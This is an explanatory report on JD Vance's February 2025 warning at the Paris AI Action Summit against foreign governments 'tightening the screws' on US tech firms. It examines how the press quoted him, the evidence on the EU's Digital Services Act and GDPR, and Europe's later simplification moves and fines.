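# JD Vance's 2025 Paris warning about foreign governments "tightening the screws" on US tech companies

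## What Vance said in Paris

On 11 February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. France hosted the summit on 10 and 11 February, with India as co-host. In the same passage, Vance criticised two European Union laws by name. News outlets quoted him within hours, some inaccurately, and the differences matter because much of the argument about his warning depends on small words such as "reports" and "considering".

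The Paris meeting followed summits at Bletchley Park in Britain and in Seoul, and it drew participants from more than 100 countries. It was Vance's first foreign trip as vice president (Euronews, 2025). David Sanger of The New York Times travelled with him that day and wrote the notes the rest of the press corps relied on. According to Sanger (2025), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of February 11, 2025*, Vance sat through a brief talk by the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and a much longer one by the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, then took the stage at 10:50 and spoke for about fifteen minutes. He did not stay for Macron's closing address, but he had lunch with Macron afterwards and met Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission (the EU's executive body), in the afternoon.

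Vance opened by saying that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not about AI safety. He then announced four points, which the full transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) gives in this order:

1. American AI would remain the "gold standard" worldwide, and the United States would be the partner of choice for other countries and for businesses.
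2. Excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".
3. AI must stay free from ideological bias, and American AI would not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship".
4. The administration would keep to a "pro-worker growth path", on which AI makes people more productive and does not replace them.

The warning to foreign governments came about five minutes into the speech, while Vance was expanding on the second of his four points. He had just said that trust between countries needed international rules that foster AI rather than strangle it, and asked "our European friends, in particular" to look at the technology with optimism.

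Roll Call's text has occasional errors, such as "intrepidation" for "trepidation", so it is worth checking against others. The American Presidency Project, an archive of presidential documents, has its own transcript. Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025), which links to that transcript, prints the four points with only trivial differences, such as "we feel strongly" for "we feel very strongly". Its extract stops before the warning, but Euronews, CBS News' *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris* and Bloomberg Government's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI* (2025) print the warning in the same words as Roll Call.

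### The key passage

The passage lasts ninety seconds. Vance had been describing American laws that keep large and small developers "on a level playing field" and a forthcoming AI action plan that would avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime". He invited other countries to follow the American model "if it makes sense for your nations", which, taken alone, leaves the choice to them.

Vance said the administration was "troubled by reports that some foreign governments are considering tightening the screws" on American technology companies "with international footprints". He said "America cannot and will not accept that" and called tightening the screws "a terrible mistake" for the United States and "for your own countries".

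Vance explained the reasoning behind that last clause elsewhere in the speech. He said near the start that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents", and later that the companies most eager for regulation are very often those that already dominate the market. When such a company asks for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whether the rules benefit the public or only the company. By that reasoning, a country that regulates heavily protects the giants it hopes to restrain and harms its own start-ups. Vance was therefore giving his audience a self-interested reason to regulate less, along with the refusal.

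Vance then turned to the two European laws. He said American innovators "already know what it's like to deal with onerous international rules", and gave the Digital Services Act (DSA) as his first example. Many of America's "most productive tech companies", he said, had to deal with its "massive regulations" on removing content and "policing so-called misinformation". He agreed that the internet should be safe, but said that stopping a predator who targets a child is different from preventing an adult "from accessing an opinion that the government thinks is misinformation".

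Vance's second example was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). He said smaller firms faced "endless legal compliance costs" or the risk of "massive fines", and that some had found it easiest "to simply block EU users". He asked the audience whether this was the future they wanted, answered no for all of them, and moved on to energy.

Vance said America "will not accept" measures that governments were *considering*. The DSA and the GDPR were in force, and with the word "already" he presented them as examples of what companies had to put up with before any further tightening. On a close reading, he did not say that America refused to accept the two laws as they stood. A listener could easily have heard it that way, and the wording does not rule it out, since the one thought follows directly on the other and "tightening the screws" could also cover tougher enforcement of an existing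 law.

### The four laws

The EU's Digital Markets Act and AI Act often come up alongside the two EU laws Vance named, but the four have quite different purposes.

The **Digital Services Act** is a 2022 EU law on how online platforms must handle illegal content, user complaints and risks to society. Its heaviest duties apply to very large online platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission enforces the law against these platforms and can fine them up to 6% of their yearly global sales. On the day of the speech, Bloomberg Government noted that the American companies X and Meta faced investigations that could lead to such fines.

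The **General Data Protection Regulation**, in force since 2018, is the EU's privacy law on how organisations may collect and use personal data. An organisation needs a legal ground, such as a person's consent, to handle this data, and people can ask to see or delete what it holds about them. The law covers firms of all sizes, including those outside the EU that offer goods or services to people there.

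The **Digital Markets Act** (DMA), also from 2022, restricts how the largest platforms may treat competitors and business users. For example, a company that runs a dominant search engine may not favour its own services over a rival's when ranking results. The DMA mainly addresses market power, while the DSA deals with content.

The 2024 **AI Act** sets safety and transparency duties for AI systems according to their risk. It bans a few uses, places strict duties on systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, and places light duties or none on most others. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against excessive AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described it as the world's first comprehensive AI law, in effect since August 2024. The first bans took effect on 2 February 2025, nine days before Vance spoke.

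Vance named a law on online content and a law on privacy but not the AI Act, which is a little odd for a speech about AI. His general remarks about excessive AI regulation could also apply to that act, and he may have thought the target was obvious.

### Which governments, and which reports

Vance named no government in the key sentence. He did not say which reports had troubled the administration, and he did not set a deadline or threaten a tariff, an investigation or any other consequence. He was more specific about authoritarian regimes that steal AI or use it for surveillance. He said the administration "will block such efforts, full stop", and that it would protect chip technology and work with allies to keep adversaries from gaining dangerous capabilities.

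Vance could have been referring to any of several news stories from the week before the speech, but nothing in the speech favors one over another.

On 5 February the Financial Times reported that the European Commission was considering using its "anti-coercion instrument" in a trade dispute with Washington. The instrument lets the Commission restrict trade in services, so it could be used against large American technology companies, according to Phakdeetham's (2025) summary of the story, *EU Prepares to Target Silicon Valley if Trump Pursues Tariffs*. In Brazil, the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo reported that the government was weighing taxes on such companies if President Trump went ahead with tariffs on steel. The finance minister, Fernando Haddad, denied the report on 10 February, the day before Vance spoke, according to *Brazil denies report of potential tax on US tech firms*.

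Both stories match the phrase "reports that some foreign governments are considering" rather well. If Vance meant them, he was warning other countries not to answer American tariffs by targeting American technology companies, and he was objecting in that sentence more to trade retaliation than to regulation.

Another possibility is a Senate hearing on 6 February, where Mike Crapo, who chairs the Senate Finance Committee, accused South Korea and the EU of advancing measures that would burden American companies with special requirements or taxes while exempting their own firms and Chinese ones. Jamieson Greer, Trump's nominee for US Trade Representative, replied that "it won't be tolerated", as The Korea Times (2025) reported. Axios' *USTR pick Greer promises aggressive digital trade agenda* (2025) adds that Crapo blamed the previous administration, which he said had "turned our back on digital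 trade rules". This hearing is the closest match to Vance's wording because it concerned more than one government and measures not yet adopted, and because Greer gave nearly the same refusal five days before Vance did.

Britain's order to Apple fits Vance's warning less well, because it had gone out in January and Britain was no longer just "considering" it. On 7 February The Washington Post revealed that British security officials had demanded access to everything that any Apple user in the world had uploaded to the company's cloud storage. The Philadelphia Inquirer also carried the story, as *U.K. orders Apple to let it spy on users’ encrypted accounts* (2025). The administration did object to the demand, as City AM's *UK orders Apple to give access to encrypted iCloud backups* later recorded, and in September Britain followed it with an order limited to British users.

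Vance may also have been referring to an EU-sponsored code of practice for advanced AI models, which was closer to the summit's subject. Bloomberg Government reported that Meta's policy lead, Joel Kaplan, had said the week before that the company would not sign the code, calling it "unworkable and infeasible".

Most commentators, including some who liked the speech, took Vance to mean Europe. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours light regulation, praised the address as a "full-throated rejection" of European-style rules. This is the natural reading, given the two laws Vance named and his remark about European friends. It is still an inference, because the key sentence could apply equally to the governments of South Korea or Brazil.

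### Misquotations

Some reports closed these gaps by changing Vance's words. Brussels Signal's *US VP Vance slams EU censorship at Paris AI Summit* quotes him as saying that the administration "is aware that" foreign governments are considering such steps, but he said that it "is troubled by reports that" they are. The change makes the administration sound certain of something it had seen reported. The article rewords other quotations too, such as by replacing "misinformation" with "disinformation". The quotations appear to have been translated out of English and back, though the article doesn't say so.

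The Los Angeles Times dropped "considering" from its paraphrase and wrote that Vance took aim at foreign governments for "tightening the screws", as if they were already doing it. Coda Story wrote that he accused "European regulators" of the tightening and warned his "European friends" to lay off the big technology companies, and it added its own "Or else". Vance had mentioned European friends about a minute before the warning, when he was asking them for optimism.

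Some coverage also confused the laws Vance discussed. In *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, an article for the news outlet GZERO, Nover (2025) wrote that Vance described EU regulations including the DSA and the AI Act as onerous, but Vance named neither the AI Act nor the DMA. Bloomberg Government quoted his line about companies that block EU users straight after his criticism of the DSA, so the line seems to be about that law. In the transcript, it is about the GDPR. The difference matters because a claim that firms leave Europe to escape privacy rules needs different evidence from a claim that they leave to escape content rules.

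### The summit declaration

The United States and Britain did not sign the summit's closing joint statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries as signatories, including China, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. That list is hard to reconcile with Coda Story's statement that every other country at the summit signed, because participants came from more than 100 countries. The signatories' broad priorities were wider access to AI, AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy", markets without excessive concentration, and more international coordination on governance. They did not commit to adopting anything like the DSA or the GDPR.

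Vance did not mention the summit declaration in his speech. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) presents his remarks on excessive regulation and ideological bias as the American reservations about it. That is plausible, but according to the Law Gazette the United States declined to give its reasons. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, mentions wide speculation that language on diversity and inclusivity had put the administration off.

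Britain gave different reasons for refusing to sign the declaration. A government spokesperson told the BBC that Britain agreed with much of the text but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" in it and too little on national security (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Five months later, a British minister gave the same account to a member of the House of Lords and added that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity (Twycross, 2025, *Baroness Twycross to Lord Effingham*). Britain's refusal is therefore poor evidence that it shared Vance's complaint about European law.

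## Whether EU law does what Vance said

Vance gave no evidence in Paris for his complaints about the two laws, but his allies and critics have since produced plenty. His remarks amount to three claims: the DSA makes platforms suppress lawful opinion, the GDPR costs small firms so much that some block Europeans, and such rules mainly burden American companies. The evidence is mixed for the claim about the DSA and fairly good for the one about the GDPR. Whether the rules mainly burden American companies depends on what one counts.

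### Lawful opinion and the DSA

The House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat* (2025) is the fullest American statement of the censorship charge. The committee's Republican staff wrote it using documents subpoenaed from technology companies. It argues that European regulators use the DSA against political speech that is "neither harmful nor illegal", and that this affects Americans because the big platforms apply one set of rules worldwide. The R Street Institute had made the complaint more briefly on the day of Vance's speech, when it called European regulation "speech-limiting".

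Much of the DSA gives this charge little support. The law leaves the definition of illegal content to national law and occasionally other EU laws, as Henna Virkkunen (2026), the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told the European Parliament. Platforms must explain removals, hear appeals and let users report posts they think are illegal.

The real argument is about Articles 34 and 35, which bind only very large online platforms and search engines of similar size. In the text published by the Council of the European Union, Article 34 obliges these companies to assess, at least once a year, the "systemic risks" their services create:

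- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- gender-based violence, and harm to public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being

Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks. It gives eleven examples, including changes to a platform's terms and conditions, content moderation and recommendation algorithms.

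Neither article orders a platform to delete a lawful post, but together they could lead it to do so:

1. The company has to look for risks in vague categories such as "negative effects on civic discourse". One of the law's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, tells it to consider information that "is not illegal", including disinformation.
2. Once it finds a risk, the company must reduce it, but the law does not say by how much.
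3. The Commission judges afterwards whether the company did enough, and can fine it if not.
4. The company therefore looks for safe options, such as the voluntary codes of conduct on disinformation and hate speech. Under another recital, following a code may count as a suitable measure, and refusing to join one without a proper explanation may count against the company.
5. The company tightens its own rules or limits the reach of doubtful posts. A lawful opinion then disappears because it broke the company's terms, and no official ever asked for its removal.

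Some provisions discourage removal. Platforms must not endanger freedom of expression, so a company that deletes too much may also break the law. The Commission has acted on this at least once. Thomas (2026) reports in *Is the EU really censoring Americans* that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Euronews it had opened an investigation into Meta over possible "shadow-banning", or quiet hiding, of political content. Still, a regulator can spot a notorious post that stayed up more easily than thousands of ordinary ones that were removed, so the pressure on platforms is probably mostly to remove content.

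The committee's staff overstate what the law says. They write that platforms "ultimately must remove" content that regulators deem misleading, but the words "misleading or deceptive content" come from the recital on assessing risks. Article 35 mentions removal only in an example about handling notices of illegal content, and a warning label or a changed algorithm could satisfy the law. The staff also cite Article 36, on crises, as a power to shut platforms down temporarily. That article lets the Commission demand action for up to three months but leaves the choice of measures to the platform. A different part of the law allows temporary restrictions on access, but only for serious and persistent violations.

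### What the committee's documents show

The committee's best evidence concerns TikTok. The House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026) quotes an internal summary from March 2024 that describes changes to TikTok's worldwide Community Guidelines as "mainly related to compliance with the Digital Services Act". The new rules covered "marginalizing speech", "misinformation that undermines public trust" and "media presented out of context", all of which could include lawful posts, and they applied to Americans as well as Europeans. This closely matches the sequence above, because a company rewrote its terms on legal advice and no regulator had to order a removal. The summary does not show whether the DSA required these particular rules or TikTok's lawyers were being cautious.

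Europeans reply that a company can keep separate rules for Europe. Claes de Vreese, a University of Amsterdam professor, told Thomas that platforms "choose to apply EU regulations to the US". The committee's staff answer that separate rules for each country would force platforms to track users' locations, cost a great deal and fail against anyone who disguises their location. Both points are fair. The choice belongs to the company, but European officials could easily predict that it would apply EU rules outside Europe too.

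Other documents suggest that the codes of conduct were not entirely voluntary. Google staff wrote in 2023 that companies didn't "really have a choice" about joining such initiatives. According to Meta's notes of a meeting in March 2024, the head of the Commission's DSA enforcement unit told platforms that if they departed from its election guidelines, they would need alternatives that were "equal or better". The staff report also counts more than 100 meetings at which regulators had an opportunity to press platforms, but the count alone doesn't show whether they made demands. De Vreese, who was invited to two of the meetings described in the report but did not attend, said that the one with the Dutch regulator was never secret.

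The most quotable example is weaker evidence. At a closed workshop in May 2025, three months after Vance spoke, the Commission presented platforms with a hypothetical post that included the words "we need to take back our country". The House Judiciary Committee's staff call this a common political statement that the Commission labelled illegal hate speech. *Debunking Republicans’ Misleading Report on the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a rebuttal by the committee's Democrats, adds the missing context that the imagined user had posted a picture of a woman in a hijab with the caption "Terrorist in disguise" and had repeatedly sent harassing messages to a 16-year-old girl.

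The Republican staff also cite requests from national authorities. A Polish research institute flagged a TikTok post for stating that electric cars are neither ecological nor economical, a request that is hard to defend. TikTok found no violation and refused. According to the House Judiciary Democrats, platforms left the post up in every case cited except a German request about a post calling for deportations. The requests show that officials have tried to restrict political speech and that platforms can refuse.

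Some of the striking episodes happened before the DSA's duties applied, so they are evidence about the Commission's habits more than about the law. In December 2022, for example, Commission staff asked platforms why an American documentary about vaccines was still available, and YouTube took it down.

The executive summaries of the two Republican reports cite no Commission order under the DSA to delete a particular lawful opinion. The closest thing to one is an August 2024 letter in which Thierry Breton, then a European commissioner, warned Elon Musk about "spillovers" into Europe from a live interview with Donald Trump on X and said he would not hesitate to make full use of his "toolbox". The Commission treated the letter as Breton's own initiative, and he resigned the next month. But the American suspicion that followed is understandable, because Breton was in charge of enforcing the DSA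 when he wrote the letter.

### The Commission's figures

The European Commission called the 2026 report "pure nonsense" and points to the posts and accounts that the DSA has helped restore. According to its *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems in two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. Independent dispute bodies reviewed about 1,800 more cases involving Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed.

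These figures show that platforms make many mistakes and that users have a remedy. They do not separate reversals concerning opinions from those concerning spam or suspended accounts, or show how many of the original removals happened because of the DSA, which is the point in dispute.

The Commission also says that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms and did not respond to reports of illegal content. This is good evidence against governments ordering deletions on a large scale. But it doesn't rule out the DSA pushing companies to tighten their terms, because decisions under the tightened terms would also be counted in the 99%. Szczepanski (2026), in *DSA*, an article for the French outlet Electron Libre, interprets the Commission's data as showing that automatic moderation became stricter because of the law.

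The Commission's enforcement record is more reassuring. It fined X for deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and restricting researchers' access, and its other two DSA fines were against online marketplaces. On 3 December 2026 it issued a preliminary finding against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some of which used AI-generated images of public figures. Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the Commission wants Meta to verify advertisers' identities and make scams easier to report. Three days earlier, the Commission had accepted Meta's promise to make its complaint systems more accessible to users, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026).

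Vance therefore overstated his case when he spoke of preventing an adult from reading an opinion the government considers misinformation. The DSA gives the Commission no general power to block such opinions, but it does give large platforms a financial reason to be wary of lawful posts, and TikTok at least appears to have acted on it.

### Small firms and the GDPR

Vance's complaint about the GDPR has better support. Much of the cost of complying with a privacy law is fixed, since a firm needs legal advice, records of the data it holds and a way to obtain consent however many customers it has. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so it can exceed a small firm's annual revenue. Regulators must keep fines proportionate, but a cautious owner may not want to rely on that.

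Some American sites did block Europeans. When the law took effect on 25 May 2018, the Los Angeles Times and the Chicago Tribune, which then had the same owner, blocked readers in the EU. That August, Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, reported that more than 1,000 American news sites were still unavailable there. These cases fit Vance's description only loosely, because many of the sites belonged to large newspaper groups. A Chicago paper earns so little from readers in Lisbon that blocking them can be cheaper than paying even a modest compliance bill.

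Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps on Google Play from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave the store and that the arrival of new apps fell by half. Because the law applied to every app offered to Europeans, there were few unaffected apps for comparison, and other changes at Google Play in 2018 may explain part of the drop.

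*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and colleagues, 2024) had a better comparison group. It used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare EU firms with similar American ones. After the GDPR, the EU firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less data processing than the American firms. The researchers estimate that the law would have had to raise the cost of data by 20% on average to produce these differences.

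Some evidence also supports Vance's argument that regulation protects incumbents. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, examined the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for tasks such as advertising and measuring traffic. Shortly after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15% fewer suppliers. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration in that market rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share. The effect had faded by the end of 2018.

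None of these studies puts a value on privacy, so they measure the law's costs but not this benefit. Storing less personal data is a cost to a firm, but it is also what the law set out to achieve. There is evidence that people wanted the protection. *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) examined a company that tracks visitors to online travel sites and found that the company could see 12.5% fewer consumers once the GDPR let people refuse tracking. The remaining consumers were easier to track over time and worth more to advertisers, which made up for part of the lost revenue.

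The Commission has accepted part of the complaint about small firms. In May 2025 it proposed exempting organisations with fewer than 750 employees from the GDPR's record-keeping duty unless their use of data carries a high risk. The existing exemption covers those with fewer than 250 employees and has wide exceptions.

### American companies

The R Street Institute accused Europe of a quest to "punish American AI market leaders at every juncture". The best figures for this view are those on GDPR fines. On the day Vance spoke, American companies had received nine of the ten largest, including €1.2 billion for Meta and €746 million for Amazon, and TikTok had received the other. However, the Irish regulator had imposed eight of the ten, and Ireland has little to gain from driving away American technology companies, many of which have their European headquarters there.

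The pattern is different under the DSA. The table below sorts the European Commission's list of regulated services, as of 6 November 2026, by the home country of the company that runs each one.

| Companies | Services with the heaviest duties, February 2025 | Same, November 2026 | Companies that have faced formal proceedings | Total fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 15 | 19 | 3 | €120 million |
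| Chinese | 4 | 4 | 4 | €750 million |
| Other | 6 | 5 | 5 | none |
| **Total** | **25** | **28** | **12** | **€870 million** |

American companies run 19 of the 28 services, or 68%. This count treats Booking.com as Dutch, although its parent company is American. All four services that the Commission has added since the speech are American: WhatsApp, ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox. The American share is lower if one counts companies instead of services, because Google runs five of the services and Meta three. Nearly half of the companies are not American, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), a guide by a law professor at Royal Holloway, University of London.

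A share of 68% fits a neutral law as well as it fits Vance's view that Europe is singling out American companies. American companies run most of the online services that Europeans use in very large numbers, so any rule for the biggest platforms would apply mostly to American ones, whatever lawmakers intended. A critic can reply that lawmakers knew this when they set the user threshold, but the share cannot settle whether they did.

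How the Commission treats companies once the law covers them is a better test, and it gives little support to the charge that the EU targets American companies. Only three of the twelve companies that have faced formal proceedings are American: Meta, Snap and X. All four Chinese companies covered by the law have faced them. Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft have received only requests for information. The largest fine, €550 million, went to the Chinese marketplace AliExpress for failing to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products (Stan, 2026, *AliExpress fine*).

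The fines look less favourable to Europe as a share of revenue. The House Judiciary Committee says X's €120 million fine was only slightly below the 6% cap, whereas AliExpress belongs to Alibaba, a far larger group. The Commission had issued no DSA fines when Vance spoke in February 2025. It was formally investigating five companies, two of them American (Meta and X) and three Chinese.

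## How Europe answered

The European leaders at the summit avoided arguing publicly with Vance. Over the next 22 months, the EU loosened some of its digital rules and fined American companies for breaking others. It loosened the rules mostly for European reasons that predated the speech, and most of the fines came under competition rules that Vance had not mentioned.

### The day of the speech

Von der Leyen heard Vance from the audience, "visibly stunned" according to Brussels Signal. He left the hall before she gave her own speech, which was mostly about investment. The published text, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, contains a plan to "mobilise" €200 billion for AI in Europe. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion, and the EU would add €50 billion.

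She spent only a few sentences on regulation. She said the AI Act was meant to provide "one single set of safety rules" for 450 million people in place of 27 national ones, and that safety was in the interest of business. She also conceded that the EU had to make things easier and promised to "cut red tape". Her point about the 27 sets of rules is a serious answer to complaints about compliance costs, at least if EU countries would otherwise have passed their own AI laws.

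Those lines were probably not a reply to Vance, though some coverage encouraged reading them as one, half defence and half concession. Bortoletto (2025), in *Von der Leyen’s “European way” to artificial intelligence*, wrote that Brussels "appeared to align with Washington". But von der Leyen did not mention Vance or either of the laws he had criticised, and Heise's *AI summit in Paris* noted that she did not respond to his attack. Her €200 billion plan involved private backers and must have been prepared before Vance spoke. She had already promised to cut red tape on 29 January, when she presented her Competitiveness Compass, a programme for simpler EU rules. Her most pointed remark, about people who want Europe to "replicate what others are doing", began with "Too often, I have heard", so she was taking up an old argument.

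Macron wanted both simpler rules and safe technology. He told a summit audience that "We will simplify" and that Europe had to "resynchronize with the rest of the world", according to DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025). Hallam reported that he said in his closing address that without some regulation people would reject AI as unreliable, and that "we need a trustworthy AI".

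Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, promised to apply the AI Act in a "very innovation-friendly" way and complained of "too much regulatory overlap" in EU law. Bortoletto adds that the Commission had already planned three simplification packages for 2025.

Bernd Lange, a German member of the European Parliament (MEP) who chairs its trade committee, made the toughest European statement quoted in *How EU wants to change AI, big tech image amid US pressure* (Birchard, 2025), a report from that day. He listed tariffs, exclusion from public contracts and market restrictions as possible countermeasures in a trade war. He had said this a week earlier, before Vance went to Paris.

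Von der Leyen and Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, met Vance that afternoon at the American ambassador's residence. Von der Leyen had issued a "blistering" statement on American steel tariffs earlier in the day, but Sanger found her "clearly restrained" in front of reporters. She praised the part of Vance's speech about optimism and did not mention their disagreement over regulation. Vance then asked the reporters to leave so the two sides could have a "real conversation".

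Trade was probably the main subject. Vance had told reporters that he expected to discuss "some trade issues, some economic issues", and the guest list his office released includes von der Leyen's trade adviser. Virkkunen was in Paris that day but is not on the list. A tariff dispute was already under way, so von der Leyen had good reason not to start a quarrel over technology law as well.

### Simplifying and enforcing

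Some Europeans had already been calling for simpler rules for the sake of Europe's own economy. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on competitiveness that von der Leyen had commissioned. He argued that heavy and inconsistent regulation was holding back European technology companies, citing the GDPR and the AI Act among other examples. Vance's complaint about small firms five months later was much the same.

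DigitalEurope, a technology lobby group in Brussels, had also warned in 2024 that "complex regulations" were limiting European companies' growth and often pushing them towards "more favorable markets", as Birchard reported. DigitalEurope's members include the largest American technology companies as well as European ones, so European lobbying is hard to separate from American lobbying.

Other Europeans thought the EU should concentrate on enforcing its existing laws. Carla Hustedt, who directs a centre on digital society at the Mercator Foundation in Germany, told Birchard that Europe had "a lot of really good regulation" and should now enforce it, but she feared that an "anti-regulation narrative" would lead it to neglect implementation. She also thought transparency rules would help European firms to adopt AI, because a company choosing a model needs to know whether it is safe, robust or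 biased.

Berjon later made a broader version of this case in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*. He agrees with Draghi that the complexity of EU rules has grown faster than their benefits. But he argues that businesses invest where they can understand the rules and predict how regulators will enforce them, and that competitiveness therefore depends on good regulation.

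A government can hold both positions, and the Commission says it does. They conflict when simplifying means delaying or dropping a protection, as happened with AI liability and the AI Act.

### AI liability

On 11 February, the day Vance spoke, the Commission adopted its work programme for 2025, which included plans to withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive. The 2022 proposal would have made it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had led to the harmful output.

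The work programme cited "no foreseeable agreement" on the proposal as the reason. Later that week, Virkkunen told the Financial Times that the aim was to make Europe more competitive, and she denied that the Commission was giving in to American pressure. Axel Voss, the German MEP in charge of the proposal, suspected pressure from industry lobbyists.

The speech cannot have caused the withdrawal, despite the suspicious timing, because the Commission takes weeks to prepare a work programme. American pressure in general is harder to rule out. Trump had been in office for three weeks, and Birchard reported that some in Brussels privately thought being friendly to big technology companies could win favour with his administration. Still, the proposal had made little progress in more than two years, so the Commission would not have needed much reason to withdraw it.

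### The digital omnibus

The "digital omnibus" of November 2025 went much further, with a package of amendments to the GDPR, the AI Act, the ePrivacy Directive (which covers cookies) and the Data Act (which covers access to data from connected products). The Commission's stated aim was to cut businesses' compliance costs, and it promised savings of €5 billion by 2029, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). The package does not amend the DSA, the first law Vance criticised.

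The part on AI became law first. It postpones deadlines in the AI Act and has been in force since July 2026 (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). The Commission originally proposed delaying the duties on high-risk AI systems by up to 16 months.

The part on data, which includes the changes to the GDPR, is still under negotiation. The EU's member states agreed their position in the Council on 21 October 2026. According to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, they want to change the Commission's proposal in some places and keep it in others:

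- **AI training.** Companies could use personal data to train AI on the ground of "legitimate interest", which does not require consent, although people could object. Cornelißen notes that many developers already rely on this ground but that its legality is disputed.
- **Personal data.** The Commission wanted to take pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, out of the GDPR's scope. The Council would keep the current definition of personal data and add rules on pseudonymisation.
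- **Cookies.** The Commission wanted people to be able to set their tracking preferences once, for example in their browser, and websites to respect them. The Council rejected this. It would instead let websites use cookies without consent for more purposes, such as measuring audience size.

The Council also wants the Commission to study whether the GDPR's demands on small and medium-sized firms are proportionate. This was Vance's concern about the law, but so far the Council is offering only a study. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. Ströbele Romero (2026) found in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Parliament's political camps were still far apart in October.

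Helen McEntee, the Irish minister who spoke for the Council, said the agreement would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights" (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). Trade unions, consumer organisations and civil society groups had called the Commission's plans the biggest step backwards for digital rights in the EU's history.

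The evidence for European causes is stronger here than for American pressure. Draghi's report and the Competitiveness Compass came before Vance's speech, and the Commission had already scheduled its simplification packages by then. The argument over cookies was also largely European. Germany and France opposed the Commission's idea because they feared it would hurt European businesses.

American companies tried to influence the package. Google was on the same side as the German government over cookies (Dachwitz, 2026, *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*), and clearer permission to train AI on personal data would help American developers at least as much as European ones. The administration's pressure may have affected how far the Commission went, especially on the AI Act, but the Commission would probably have proposed something similar without it.

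### Fines and orders

While it was easing some rules, the Commission continued to act against American companies. These are its main fines on them since the speech:

| Date | Company | Law | Fine | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Apple | DMA | €500 million | Stopping app developers from freely directing users to cheaper offers elsewhere |
| April 2025 | Meta | DMA | €200 million | Making users either pay or accept the combining of their data for advertising |
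| September 2025 | Google | General competition law | €2.95 billion | Favouring its own online advertising services |
| December 2025 | X | DSA | €120 million | Deceptive design and lack of transparency |
| July 2026 | Google | DMA | €890 million | Favouring its own services in search results and restricting app developers |

Only the fine on X came under a law that Vance named. The company is challenging it in court with the US government's support. National regulators enforce the GDPR, so it does not appear in the table. Some businesses that gain from the other fines are also American.

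The European Commission also set rules for competition in AI. On 16 July 2026 it ordered Google to give rival AI services equal access to features on Android phones and to share search data with other search engines, according to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

The Google fines followed a week later. The Straits Times' *Google hit with $1.3 billion EU fine* (2026; the sum is in Singapore dollars) quotes Virkkunen as saying the DMA secures a "fair and level playing field". Vance had used almost the same phrase in Paris to praise American law. Asked about American objections, the EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, said the Commission had a duty to make sure companies respected EU laws.

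Google replied that the law makes its products worse. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, said the company had to remove search features that Europeans love, such as instant hotel prices, and dismantle safety protections in its app store. He blamed a "small group of self-serving complainants" and said European consumers and businesses would suffer. This objection is stronger than one about the size of the fine, because a rule that helps rival booking sites can also make searching less convenient.

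The €890 million fine was small for a company of Google's size. It was roughly a quarter of 1% of the yearly revenue of Google's parent, Alphabet, while the DMA allows penalties of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The Commission also praised Google's progress towards compliance, which made further daily penalties unlikely. Apple agreed in August 2026 to replace its fees for apps distributed outside its European app store with a 5% commission on digital transactions.

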